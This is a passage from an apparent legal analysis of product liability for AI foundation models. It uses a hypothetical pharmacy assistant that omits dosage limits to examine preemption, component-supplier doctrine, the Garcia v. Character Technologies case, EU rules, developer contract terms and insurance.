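For the refill assistant, a plan could allow retraining to make it omit dosage limits less often, if the new version did not fail in any of 30 million test conversations and did no worse on a fixed set of other tasks. The company could release the repair as soon as it passed. But the device maker would usually be the integrator, which can only plan for changes it controls. If the developer replaced the underlying model, the new version might fall outside the plan, and an integrator might prefer to keep the old version, despite its known failure mode, until the FDA had reviewed the new one.

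Change plans also weaken one argument for *Riegel*, that it seems unfair to hold a manufacturer liable for not changing a design it had no permission to change. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a musician sued a drug manufacturer after losing her arm following an injection. The Supreme Court allowed her claim despite the FDA's approval of the drug's label, largely because the manufacturer could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the agency. A plaintiff could argue that a device maker with an approved plan was similarly free to make the repair. Courts might still hold that *Riegel* bars the claim, because that decision was based on the wording of the device statute, which did not apply in *Wyeth*.

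### Proposals for federal AI law to override state law

Several proposals in Congress would replace state AI rules with federal ones, which lawyers call preemption. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had been circulating a draft AI safety bill on Capitol Hill when Politico published it on 16 October 2026. The draft would override some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not child-safety or civil-rights laws, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

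*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) mainly compares Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Both would override state laws aimed at frontier AI, such as California's S.B. 53. But Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk. The federal government would have to persuade a federal court to block the model.

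The draft apparently would not stop the pharmacy patient from suing for damages. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, cited federal rules for high-risk medical devices as a precedent for preemption, but said that the draft "preserves the role of state common law on liability". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes his response and objects that the draft was not the very strong federal standard that Anthropic had said preemption should require. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the preemption wording.

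Anthropic (2026) is clearer in its own policy framework, where it opposes preempting common-law claims and says that complying with federal rules should not bring immunity or even a presumption against liability. Those terms would rule out a result like *Riegel* if Congress wrote them into the bill.

A statute's exact wording matters because courts can bar claims that the statute never mentions, as the Supreme Court did in *Riegel*. Even a clause that expressly preserves lawsuits may not be enough. The federal car safety law states that meeting a federal standard doesn't exempt anyone from common-law liability. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court nevertheless barred a claim that a 1987 car should have had a driver's airbag, because the government had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several kinds of restraint. An AI bill would therefore need to preserve damages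 claims and state that courts should not find them barred by implication. Anthropic's framework includes both points.

Developers have a reasonable case for uniform rules. A hosted model is the same in every state, and its developer can't easily follow fifty sets of instructions about testing and reporting. Anthropic (2025) endorsed S.B. 53 but said it would prefer federal rules to a "patchwork" of state ones. Juries can also disagree. One might find the pharmacy's model defective because it lacked a rule against discussing doses in long conversations, and another might blame the same rule for leaving a patient without an urgent answer. A federal agency could compare the effects on both groups of patients and set a single rule.

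These arguments work better for rules about testing and disclosure than for damages. A verdict makes the developer pay but leaves it free to keep one model for the whole country and choose its own fix. Removing damages claims would also end the discovery process that exposed the ignition switch defect, and would leave injured people to bear their own losses unless Congress created a compensation fund.

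The proposed federal rules don't cover the same harms either. Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only if there was a risk that a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. A missing dosage limit that seriously injures ten people a year wouldn't qualify. If such a law also ended state claims, no one could make the developer pay for the harm or fix the model. Device patients also lose claims, but they at least get a detailed federal review in exchange.

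If Congress wants to reward developers that pass a federal review, it could protect them from liability only for failure modes the reviewer examined, and end the protection when the developer learns something important the reviewer did not know. The developer in the pharmacy example might then be protected at release, but it would become liable for later injuries if it received reports of missing dosage limits and left the model unchanged.

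## The model developer as a component supplier

Medtronic and Philips sold finished devices under their own names, but a foundation model developer usually sells a component, and the pharmacy patient may never have heard of the developer. American law is more lenient towards makers of components than towards makers of finished products, so the developer will want the court to treat its model as a component.

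### When the maker of a part is liable

Section 5 of the Third Restatement makes the seller of a component liable for harm from the finished product in two situations:

1. The component is defective in itself, and the defect causes the harm.
2. The seller substantially participates in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

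Takata's airbag inflators belong in the first category. A component is "defective in itself" under the same tests as any other product, so the pharmacy patient would still have to prove a design defect or an inadequate warning. In the second category, the component need not be defective.

The Tennessee Supreme Court adopted section 5 in *Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001), a case about an injury at a microwave oven factory. Komatsu had supplied metal presses, each with an infrared beam that stopped the machine if anything crossed it. Another firm's layout for the production line put a robot in the path of the last press's beam, so the factory had to switch the beam off. McArthur Davis was removing a piece of scrap metal when a colleague restarted the line, and the press crushed his hand. A federal trial court had ruled for Komatsu because the presses were safe when they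 left its factory. The Tennessee court noted that every court to consider the component rule had accepted it.

Under the commentary to section 5, a supplier substantially participates if it designs a component specifically for the product, helps to change the product to accept the component, or plays a substantial role in choosing which component to use. Merely building a part to the buyer's specifications or giving technical advice doesn't count.

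### Why suppliers of sound parts escape liability

If suppliers were liable for every product that contained their parts, a company that sells valves to a thousand manufacturers would have to check a thousand designs. Mansfield (1995), in *Reflections on Current Limits on Component and Raw Material Supplier Liability*, argues that the cost of collecting and passing on warnings about each use could drive cheap general-purpose parts off the market. In his reading of the cases, the supplier of such a part is liable for its design or warnings only if the part is dangerous in most or all of its uses.

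In *Crossfield v. Quality Control Equipment* (1993), a worker caught her glove in the chain of a machine for cleaning pig intestines and sued the company that supplied the chain. The supplier knew of the danger and had redesigned the machine to remove it. A federal appeals court still overturned the jury's verdict against the supplier, because the chain itself was not defective. Proof that a supplier knew of a danger therefore does little to help a plaintiff who can't also show that the component was defective or that the supplier took part in the product's design.

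The largest group of component cases concerned du Pont's Teflon, which a company called Vitek used in implants for the jaw joint. The FDA let Vitek sell them in 1983, but surgeons later found that the implants were breaking up and that patients were losing bone. Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990, and patients sued du Pont. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, count 651 lawsuits by 1,605 patients and spouses in more than 40 states.

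Each implant contained about five cents' worth of du Pont's material, and du Pont had earned a few thousand dollars in total from the implants. It had told buyers that it did not make the material for medical use and that they had to rely on their own medical judgment. Du Pont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost it over $40 million. Federal appeals courts reasoned that a rule making du Pont liable would force it to keep "an expert in every finished product manufacturer's line of business".

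Mansfield was not neutral, having represented du Pont in these cases, but the courts largely agreed with him. A foundation model developer could make the same argument, since it can't review the design of thousands of integrators' products either. The comparison is weaker on defect. Du Pont's Teflon had the normal properties of the material, and Vitek chose to put it in a joint that grinds and bears weight. A model that stops following an instruction has failed at something nearly every integrator buys it to do.

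### Whether a model is like sand, a switch or an engine

The commentary to section 5 states that a basic raw material such as sand can only be contaminated, not defectively designed. Fischer (2002) discusses an example of contamination from the Second Restatement, coffee beans containing arsenic. Sand is a poor comparison for a model, because the developer chose how to train the model and could have trained it differently.

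A switch is a closer comparison, because it is designed for a limited job. National Law Review describes a case about a switch that Sensata made for cars' cruise control systems. The switch was dangerous only if its circuit always carried current, it sat at certain angles, and the brake system produced a strong enough vacuum. The car's design determined all three conditions, and the court applied the component rule in Sensata's favour.

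An engine maker can also escape liability, even though an engine performs more of the finished product's function. In a case that reached the Fifth Circuit, the families of people who had died sued Fuji over the lack of adequate warnings on a generator containing a Fuji engine. The trial court held that Fuji had made only a component and owed the users no duty.

A model resembles an engine more than a switch or sand, since it supplies much of what the finished product does. But courts care more about whether a part fails at its own job than about how important it is. In *Kellar v. Inductotherm* (1978), a worker fell into a pit that his employer had left around a furnace. The court ruled for the furnace's maker because the worker alleged no fault in how the furnace heated and stored metal.

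If a pharmacy's software never gives the model the dosage limit, the model is in the same position as that furnace. If the software supplies the limit and the model leaves it out, the model itself has failed. The developer's best reply would be to argue, under Mansfield's rule, that a forgotten instruction is harmless in a recipe app or a travel guide, so the danger arises only in certain products. The patient would answer that models lose track of instructions in every product with long conversations, and many of those products give advice people rely on. The patient has the better argument, but the outcome is uncertain. Fischer finds that decisions about sound components in unsafe products often look "confused and contradictory".

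### Warning about somebody else's part

The US Supreme Court's *Air and Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019) dealt with the reverse problem, in which a manufacturer's product becomes dangerous because of a part that others add. The defendants sold pumps, blowers and turbines for Navy ships without the asbestos insulation or parts the equipment needed. The Navy or other firms added the asbestos later, and two veterans developed fatal cancers. According to Midpage's *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries*, their families sued the equipment makers because the asbestos companies were bankrupt and the Navy was probably immune.

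The Court ruled for the families, six to three. As SCOTUSblog's *Air and Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* summarises the holding, a manufacturer must warn if three conditions hold:

- Its product requires the added part.
- It knows or has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous in its intended use.
- It has no reason to believe that users will realise this.

The dissenters would have left the duty to warn with whoever made the dangerous part. The ruling covers only maritime law, which federal judges develop themselves. Faegre Drinker's *A Component Part Supplier's Duty to Warn* contrasts the ruling with the commentary to section 5, under which a supplier generally must warn only about its own product.

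If state courts adopted the rule, it would mainly affect integrators. A refill assistant can't work without a model, so a software firm that let each pharmacy connect a model of its choice would have to warn about dangers it knew of in those models. The developer would owe a similar warning if its own product needed a dangerous addition. For example, if a downloadable model needed separate software to manage long conversations, and the developer knew that the usual software deletes early instructions, it would have to tell integrators.

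### Three versions of the pharmacy example

In *AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025), Beatriz Botero Arcila, a law professor at Sciences Po, draws on the component cases to propose that courts consider each company's expertise, the stage at which precautions are most efficient, the context in which the system operates, whether a supplier should have foreseen particular uses and risks, and how much each company contributed to the harm. Under these factors, the outcome for the pharmacy's model depends on what the integrator and the developer each did.

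In the first version, the integrator writes the standing instructions and connects the patients' records but does not train the model further. The developer knows the model best, and if it sells to health companies, it can easily foresee that some will use it to discuss doses. The patient would argue that the model itself is defective. The developer might have a defence if it had given an expert integrator a specific warning.

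The separate check described earlier costs an integrator one cent per long conversation and catches 80% of failures. If every integrator used it, they would spend $5 million a year and prevent $40 million of harm, a net gain of $35 million. The developer's $20 million fix would have a net gain of $30 million. The check produces a larger net gain than the fix only if integrators with more than about 86% of the traffic use it, which is unlikely when many of them don't know about the problem. A court should therefore be slow to accept that integrators could have dealt with the failure more cheaply, unless the developer had told them how.

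In the second version, the integrator fine-tunes the model on its own refill messages, and the failure rate rises from one to five per million long conversations. If the original failures still occur, one failure in five comes from the original model and the other four from the fine-tuning. The patient has to show that the developer's defect more likely than not caused her injury, and a one-in-five chance isn't enough. If fine-tuning had raised the rate only to 1.5 per million, two-thirds of the failures would have happened without it, and she could win against the developer.

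She may be able to get better evidence than these averages. An expert could run her own conversation thousands of times on both the original model and the fine-tuned version. If the original dropped the limit nearly as often, that would be good evidence against the developer. The expert would need both sets of weights and the full conversation, including instructions the patient never saw.

In the third version, the developer's engineers help design the refill assistant. They decide to state the dosage limit once, at the beginning, and to leave out the separate check. The developer has substantially participated in the integration, so the patient can sue it over the assistant's design even if the model itself is no worse than any other.

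This rule could discourage useful help, because a developer worried about liability might refuse to discuss a customer's design at all. The engineers who know the model best are the most likely to recommend the check. It would cost an integrator with 5 million long conversations $50,000 a year and prevent $400,000 of harm. The developer could reduce its liability risk by publishing the same recommendation for all integrators, since general technical advice doesn't count as participation.

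### Garcia v. Character Technologies

A court has applied the component rule to a company accused of supplying the technology behind a chatbot. In April 2023, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III began using Character.AI, an app that lets people talk to chatbots playing celebrities and fictional characters. According to his mother's complaint, he became attached to a chatbot playing Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones* and grew withdrawn. His parents took away his phone in February 2024. He found it five days later, exchanged messages with the chatbot, and died by suicide.

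His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google that October. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, the founders, had developed a language model called LaMDA at Google. In 2021 Google refused to release it, citing its safety and fairness policies, and the two men left to start Character Technologies. Google began supplying the company with cloud computing in May 2023. In August 2024 the companies announced a $2.7 billion deal in which Google licensed Character Technologies' model and rehired both founders.

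On 21 May 2025, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* continue. At that stage, the judge had to accept Garcia's factual allegations as true. Courts don't usually treat words and ideas as products, so the judge separated them from the app's design. Garcia could bring product liability claims over alleged defects such as the lack of age checks, the chatbots' human mannerisms, and users' inability to exclude indecent content. The judge reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of these alleged defects.

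Google argued that the app contained none of its proprietary parts. The judge agreed that Google would not be a component supplier if Character Technologies had merely used similar technology that Google had made public. That protects a developer whose published research paper others use. But Garcia alleged that the underlying model was "invented and initially built at Google" and that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app. The judge allowed the component claim, which alleged that the model's human-like nature was the defect.

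The ruling is less convincing on Google's participation in the integration. The judge relied mainly on Google's supply of cloud computing and specialised chips, which the complaint alleged the app could not exist without. But renting computers to a company doesn't amount to helping design the software it runs on them. Under the commentary to section 5, technical services alone are not enough to count as participation, and another court could easily reach a different result. Google told Law360 that it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it.

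The judge also let Garcia claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies' wrongdoing, which requires actual knowledge and substantial assistance. Garcia relied on Google employees' research into the dangers of the company's own models, and the judge found that this could support an inference that Google knew the app was defective. A developer's safety research could therefore help plaintiffs even when another company sold the finished product.

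In *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability*, Sayidali concludes that suppliers who help customise a system should make sure the whole system is safe. She suggests they could require safety tests or content filters before a customer builds their model into a consumer product. That would protect users, but a developer that designed and supervised those safeguards for each customer would also participate more in the integration.

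The case never reached a jury. A filing of 7 January 2026 showed that Garcia had reached an agreement with Character Technologies, its founders and Google (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The defendants also settled four other cases. They did not disclose the terms, and the filings contain no admission of liability (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026).

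The May 2025 order is therefore only one trial judge's view of what Garcia would have been allowed to try to prove. Supplier liability became a more pressing question in October 2026, when Character.AI went bankrupt (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Anyone with an unpaid claim against the company now has the same reason to pursue Google that Vitek's patients had to pursue du Pont.

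### Who has to prove a substantial alteration

A substantial alteration is a change by someone else that is large enough to shift responsibility away from the original maker. Fine-tuning is the obvious candidate for a foundation model, but its effects are hard to separate from those of the original training, so whoever has the burden of proof will often lose.

Section 402A of the Second Restatement applies only if a product reaches the user without substantial change, and courts commonly make the plaintiff prove this. A New Mexico jury instruction, NMOneSource's *Strict products liability; component part*, is more helpful to plaintiffs because a change relieves the supplier only if the change itself was a cause of the harm. Under that rule, if a model was already omitting dosage limits before an integrator fine-tuned it to write friendlier messages, the fine-tuning wouldn't excuse the developer.

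The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill that the nonprofit published in July 2026 for state legislatures, puts the burden on the developer. It would treat the most capable AI models as products and their developers as manufacturers. To escape that role, a developer would have to prove two things:

- Someone else materially changed the model's capabilities, behavior or risks in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen.
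- That change was the proximate cause of the harm.

Routine fine-tuning, prompting and connecting a model to data would not count as substantial alterations. Neither would a change that the developer should have known its release would allow. A developer that published a model's weights would therefore probably remain responsible if someone used a well-known method to remove the safeguards.

Durbin and Hawley's summary of the AI LEAD Act does not specify who must prove that an integrator substantially modified a model and so counts as a developer. Courts would probably place that burden on whoever wanted the integrator treated as a developer, which could be the patient or the original developer. If the integrator and the original developer both contributed to the harm, the patient could recover all her losses from either one.

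Suppose the pharmacy's fine-tuning is routine and raises the failure rate to five per million. Under the model bill, the developer couldn't use the alteration defence, even though the fine-tuning caused four in five failures. If the court found the model defective and both companies' conduct a proximate cause, the patient could collect all the damages from the developer, which could then seek perhaps 80% of them from the pharmacy. This would give the developer a strong reason to build models that stay safe after fine-tuning, but it might also leave the developer paying for other firms' mistakes if those firms ran out of money.

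The model bill's burden of proof makes sense when fine-tuning happens on the developer's own servers, because the developer has both versions and can compare them. It makes less sense for downloaded weights, since the developer may never have seen the altered version. A legislature could instead place the burden on whichever company held the altered version, and let the court infer that the version would have hurt that company's case if the company deleted it.

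### Component makers under the European directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive holds the maker of a defective component liable alongside the maker of the finished product. The component must have made the product defective, and the product's maker must have integrated it or agreed to its integration. The patient doesn't need to show that the developer took part in designing the refill assistant, and she can claim her full loss from either company.

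The directive counts intangible items and "related services" as components. MLex's *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU* suggests that a model could be a related service, like the traffic data a navigation system needs. It also points out that *Krone*, the ruling about bad advice in a newspaper, concerned a finished product, not a component. If courts accept that distinction, the developer will find it harder to argue that its model only supplies information.

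A component maker has a defence if it proves that the finished product was defective because of that product's design or its manufacturer's instructions. If the pharmacy's software cut the dosage limit out of the conversation before it reached the model, the developer should win. If the logs show that the model received the limit and failed to apply it, the defence should fail. The developer could still argue that the integrator should have added a check, but the model would be defective with or without one.

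A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control, and then supplies it, also becomes a manufacturer. It can avoid liability by proving that the defect lies in a part it didn't change. For example, a firm that replaces a car's brakes could use this defence against a claim about the steering. An integrator that has fine-tuned a model may have changed weights throughout it, so its best evidence would be tests showing that the original model failed just as often.

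### What happened when implant suppliers faced lawsuits

Du Pont won its cases but stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning, which had supplied materials for breast implants and other devices, left the permanent implant market in 1992. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Suppliers lost little revenue by leaving, because implants accounted for only a tiny fraction of their sales.

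Galasso and Luo used these events to measure how suppliers' liability affects their customers' inventions. They compared American patents for implants with patents for other medical devices, using applications from 1985 to 1995. They identified implant technologies by searching the patents' text and selecting categories in which at least 80% of patents concerned implants. They left out jaw and breast implants, because the failures of those products could have discouraged inventors directly.

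After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to patenting of other devices, which had followed a similar trend until then. American companies' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign companies, which had better access to foreign suppliers. Polymer makers' patenting did not fall significantly. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices cost society at least $4.1 billion a year, though they don't subtract any benefit from fewer product failures.

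Their explanation uses a simple model of a supplier with one risky market and many safe ones. In the risky market, the most that buyers would pay for the material ranges evenly from 0 to 1, so a share 1 − *p* of them buy at price *p*. If each sale brings an expected liability cost of *l*, the supplier earns (*p* − *l*)(1 − *p*). Its profit is highest at a price of (1 + *l*)/2, where it equals (1 − *l*)²/4. As *l* approaches 1, the price rises to the most that any buyer would pay and the profit falls to zero. The supplier then leaves the risky market and keeps selling in the others.

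Congress responded with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998. The Act protects suppliers of implant materials and parts from liability unless they make or sell the implant, or their materials don't meet the agreed specifications. It also lets suppliers leave a lawsuit early. Implant patenting recovered gradually four to five years later, though Galasso and Luo treat this as an illustration and not a precise measure of the Act's effect.

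They expect that something similar could happen in AI, where harms are hard to predict and many of the firms building products are small. In the pharmacy example, if patients recover 60% of their losses, the developer's liability comes to 6 cents per long conversation, while the fix costs 4 cents. If the developer earns 8 cents from each conversation before these costs, its best option is to pay for the fix and keep the remaining 4 cents. If it earns only 3 cents, its best option is to stop offering long conversations.

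But du Pont had no defect to fix, because its material met its specifications. The only sure way to avoid more lawsuits was to stop selling it for implants. The implant study is therefore good evidence that lawsuits against makers of sound parts can do serious damage, but weaker evidence against holding a developer liable for a known defect in its own model, since the developer can reduce its liability by repairing the model. A law like the 1998 Act could reasonably protect a developer whose model worked properly inside a badly designed product, as long as it didn't also protect a developer that ignored a known defect such as missing dosage limits.

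Other research suggests that liability doesn't always discourage innovation. W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found in 1993 that American manufacturers with higher liability insurance costs tended to spend more on research, possibly because they were developing safer products. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, a later study of medical devices by Galasso and Luo, found that lawsuits reduced the number of new products in the affected category but did not slow companies' patenting. The lawsuits also appeared to lead to safer devices.

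Health care is probably worth far more to AI developers than implants were to du Pont, so they are unlikely to abandon it altogether. But they might well stop serving small, risky markets, such as dosing advice for rare diseases or companion apps for teenagers. Or they could keep selling on harsher terms. The polymer suppliers that stayed in the implant market often required customers to cover any legal costs and to prove they had enough insurance or other assets to pay them. A developer could demand the same from a small pharmacy software company, unless the law made such promises unenforceable.

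## Contracts, insurance and insolvency: who pays in the end

The contract between the developer and the integrator can't reduce what either company owes the pharmacy patient, because she never signed it. But it can determine which company ends up paying, and so whether the company able to repair the model has a financial reason to do it. Insurance and bankruptcy can then change who bears the loss.

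### How a judgment is divided

Suppose the patient wins $5 million against both companies, and the jury finds the developer 80% responsible. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the whole sum from either company, though only once. A company that pays more than its share can then recover the excess from the other, which is called contribution. Indemnity shifts the whole loss from one company to another. It can come from a contract or from general law, as when a shop sells a sealed product and recovers everything from the manufacturer.

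Many American states have cut back joint and several liability. Florida has mostly abolished it, and Texas generally applies it only to a defendant with more than half the responsibility. California keeps it for losses such as medical bills, but each defendant usually owes only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering. California courts make an exception for companies that are strictly liable for supplying the same defective product. The rule matters most when one company can't pay. If the integrator has no money, the patient can collect $5 million from the developer under joint and several liability, but only $4 million if each company owes just its share.

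Under the European Union's new directive, the patient can claim her full loss from either company, and the companies cannot limit that right by contract. The directive mostly leaves it to national law to decide how the companies then share the cost.

### Developers' standard terms

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement divide risk in broadly similar ways.

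| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on each side's liability | Fees from the previous 12 months | Payments from the previous 12 months |
| Main exceptions to the cap | Indemnities | Indemnities, gross negligence, wilful misconduct |
| Promise about quality | None: "as is" | Service will materially match its documentation |
| Developer indemnifies customer for | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
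| Customer indemnifies developer for | Claims related to its inputs or data, or to breaches of usage rules | Claims related to its applications or content, or to breaches of the agreement |

Neither company promises to cover a customer whose user is injured by the model. OpenAI also expressly declines to guarantee "that defects will be corrected". Its promise that the service will match the documentation adds little, because a developer could keep that promise by documenting the missing dosage limits without fixing them. OpenAI's current agreement dates from January 2026. It keeps the 12-month cap, according to *OpenAI Business Terms*, a page from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. The page also quotes the exceptions for gross negligence and wilful misconduct.

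OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, state that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. OpenAI could therefore argue that a pharmacy that used the model for doses took on the risk, though a reminder about an existing prescription may not count as treatment.

If the developer knew about the defect, the cap on its liability might not apply. OpenAI's terms have an exception for gross negligence, and an integrator would argue that leaving a known and dangerous failure in place meets that standard. Anthropic's terms have no such exception, but California law governs them for most customers outside Europe. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), California's Supreme Court held that a contract can't limit damages for wilful injury. A written decision to accept ten serious injuries a year might count as wilful, but repeatedly postponing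 a repair in favour of other work probably wouldn't.

### The cap in the pharmacy example

Suppose the integrator with 1% of the traffic pays the developer 10 cents per long conversation, or $500,000 a year. The table shows who bears the patient's $5 million judgment, assuming courts enforce the contract and apply the cap to claims for contribution.

| Contract | Patient collects from | Developer's final cost | Integrator's final cost |
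|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | Either | $4 million | $1 million |
| Cap only | Integrator | $0.5 million | $4.5 million |
| Cap only | Developer | $4.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Integrator indemnifies developer | Either | $0 | $5 million |

With a cap alone, who bears the loss depends on which company the patient pursues. The cap protects both companies, so whichever pays her first has trouble recovering the excess from the other. She will often find the pharmacy's software firm first, because its name is on the assistant. That firm then bears 90% of the loss, although the jury found it only 20% responsible and it can't change the model's weights.

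An indemnity is worse for the integrator because the cap doesn't apply to it. OpenAI's clause covers any claim "related to" a customer's application, which fits the patient's claim well. Anthropic's clause is narrower. Anthropic could argue that the claim relates to the pharmacy's inputs, which included the dosage limit, but the pharmacy could fairly reply that the limit was correct and the model ignored it.

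Courts may not enforce these clauses in full. Many states require especially clear wording before one company has to pay for another's negligence, and OpenAI's clause doesn't mention OpenAI's own negligence. Large customers can also negotiate different terms. But disputes under either company's standard terms go to private arbitration, so an integrator that finds evidence of a known defect may never present it in a public court.

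### Losses that are only financial

A failure mode that injures nobody can still cost an integrator a great deal in refunds, replacing faulty work or rebuilding its product. O'Neill and Damsky (2025), in *Testing The Boundaries Of Product Liability For AI Products*, warn that most states bar tort claims for purely financial losses that arise from a contract, under what is called the economic loss rule. Plaintiffs generally need a bodily injury or damage to property other than the defective product itself.

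*East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986) was a maritime case about ship turbines that had damaged only themselves. The US Supreme Court left the loss to contract law because a commercial buyer can bargain for a warranty or a lower price. A buyer of model access who accepts "as is" terms has little left to claim under contract law.

Many common model failures therefore fall outside product liability:

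| Failure | Usual loss | Likely product liability claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Refill message omits a dosage limit | Physical injury | Yes |
| Faulty code closes an online shop for a day | Lost sales | No |
| Legal brief cites an invented case | Fees and penalties | No |
| Bookkeeping agent miscalculates tax | Interest and fines | No |
| Control agent floods a warehouse | Ruined goods | Yes |

A single incident can cause both financial loss and property damage. O'Neill and Damsky imagine an insurer whose AI wrongly flags claims as possible fraud after a hurricane. Payments stop for weeks, and rain gets in through unrepaired roofs. The late payment is a financial loss, but the water and mould damage people's homes, so the homeowners could try a product claim for that damage.

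Other laws cover some non-physical harms, including defamation, discrimination and leaks of private data. For the others, the developer has little legal reason to repair costly failures before less costly ones. A coding error that costs 10,000 integrators $5,000 each does $50 million of harm, the same as the missing dosage limits, but product liability gives the developer no reason to fix the error.

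### Whether integrators would bargain for repairs

Some economists would argue that it doesn't matter which company the law or the contract makes liable. The argument comes from Ronald Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), which showed that if bargaining costs nothing, the parties will agree on the efficient precaution whichever of them is initially liable.

In the pharmacy example, suppose patients recover 60% of their losses and indemnities leave integrators with the entire bill. The integrators then pay $30 million a year, or 6 cents per long conversation. The fix costs 4 cents, so the developer could repair the model, raise its price by 5 cents and leave everyone better off. If it refused, it would lose customers to a developer that offered the repair.

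This works only if integrators know about the failure. An integrator with 1% of the traffic has an expected injury liability of $300,000 a year, but it will see a serious injury only once a decade. It would need about 3 million test conversations for a good chance of observing even one failure. At 10 cents each, those tests would cost as much as a year's expected liability, and they would not show whether a rival's model is better.

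The developer could tell its customers the failure rate before and after the repair. If they doubted the figures, it could offer to indemnify them for injuries caused by missing dosage limits. The standard terms include no such offer, although it would cost the developer almost nothing if the fix worked.

The contracts do contain indemnities for intellectual property claims, which are the best evidence for the bargaining argument. In 2023, several developers began offering to cover copyright claims because business customers had read about the lawsuits, worried about being sued, and asked for protection. Customers give much less attention to a failure that occurs once per million conversations.

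Bargaining power is uneven too. Anthropic can change its standard terms or end a customer's contract on 30 days' notice, and a small pharmacy software firm is unlikely to get a clause rewritten. Competition between developers helps integrators, especially those that haven't fine-tuned a model and can switch fairly easily. But an integrator can't effectively threaten to leave for a safer model unless it knows which model is safer.

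Integrators also have a reason to let others pay, because once the developer repairs a hosted model, every customer can use the new version. If 100 firms with equal traffic each offered the $300,000 that the failure costs them, the developer would receive $30 million for a $20 million fix. If 40 of them wait for the others to pay, the offers total only $18 million. The developer can avoid this by charging every customer more for the repaired version, but customers must again believe the repair works.

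The argument is strongest where one customer is very large and has its own testing staff. If a national pharmacy chain persuades the developer to retrain the model, smaller firms benefit without bargaining. In other cases, its premises mostly fail for rare, serious defects. Even if the parties bargained perfectly, they would ignore the 40% of losses that patients never recover, because none of them pays for those losses.

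### Making indemnities void

Legislatures could stop developers from passing these losses down the supply chain. The Future of Life Institute's model bill, which treats frontier developers as manufacturers, would void any clause that requires another company to indemnify a frontier developer for liability under the bill, and any term that waives or limits claims under it. An integrator's claim for contribution would probably count as a claim under the bill, so the 12-month cap would be void too.

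The bill tells courts how to divide the loss instead. They would consider how far each company's work caused the harm, how much its decisions contributed to the defect, how close its actions were to the injury, and what information it had about the model's behavior and risks. The last factor should put a larger share on a developer that knew about a defect and did not disclose it. The bill would also void contract terms that choose where a dispute is heard, but federal law protects arbitration agreements, and a state probably couldn't override that protection.

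The main objection to voiding indemnities is that they can be a sensible way to share risk. An integrator may want to use a model for something the developer advised against, such as calculating doses for newborn babies. The integrator knows the patients, decides whether a nurse checks each answer, and may be able to insure the activity. If it can promise to cover the developer's losses, the developer can sell to it at the ordinary price. If the law voids that promise, the developer may refuse the sale or raise prices for everyone, including makers of recipe apps that create almost no risk.

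This objection is good against voiding every indemnity, but weak where the loss comes from a defect in the model itself. Most American states already restrict clauses in construction contracts that make a subcontractor pay for a contractor's own negligence. An AI law could similarly let the integrator cover claims about its own instructions, data and choice of use, but void the integrator's promise to cover defects that the developer knew about and failed to disclose or repair. The companies would then argue over which kind of claim they had, but that argument would at least be about who could have prevented the injury.

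### What insurers have done

Insurers could in principle spot patterns of injury that small integrators can't. A company that insured integrators with 40% of the pharmacy traffic would see about four of the ten serious injuries each year, might notice that they involved the same model, and could charge less to firms that switched to a repaired version. After paying a claim, an insurer can usually sue others in its customer's place, but it gets only the rights the customer had, so the developer's cap would limit its claim as well.

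So far, insurers have mostly tried to limit their exposure. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American policies, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability insurance from January 2026, including one for product claims. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for several types of professional and management cover. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to offer policies excluding AI risks, though AIG said it had no plans at that time to use its exclusions.

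Insurers worry most that one model could fail in many insured firms at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a developer's mistake that caused thousands of losses at once. Suppose an update to the pharmacy's model made missing limits 100 times as common. Within a month there would be about 83 serious injuries and over $400 million in losses. Insuring 40 different pharmacy firms would do little to spread an insurer's risk, because they all use the same model.

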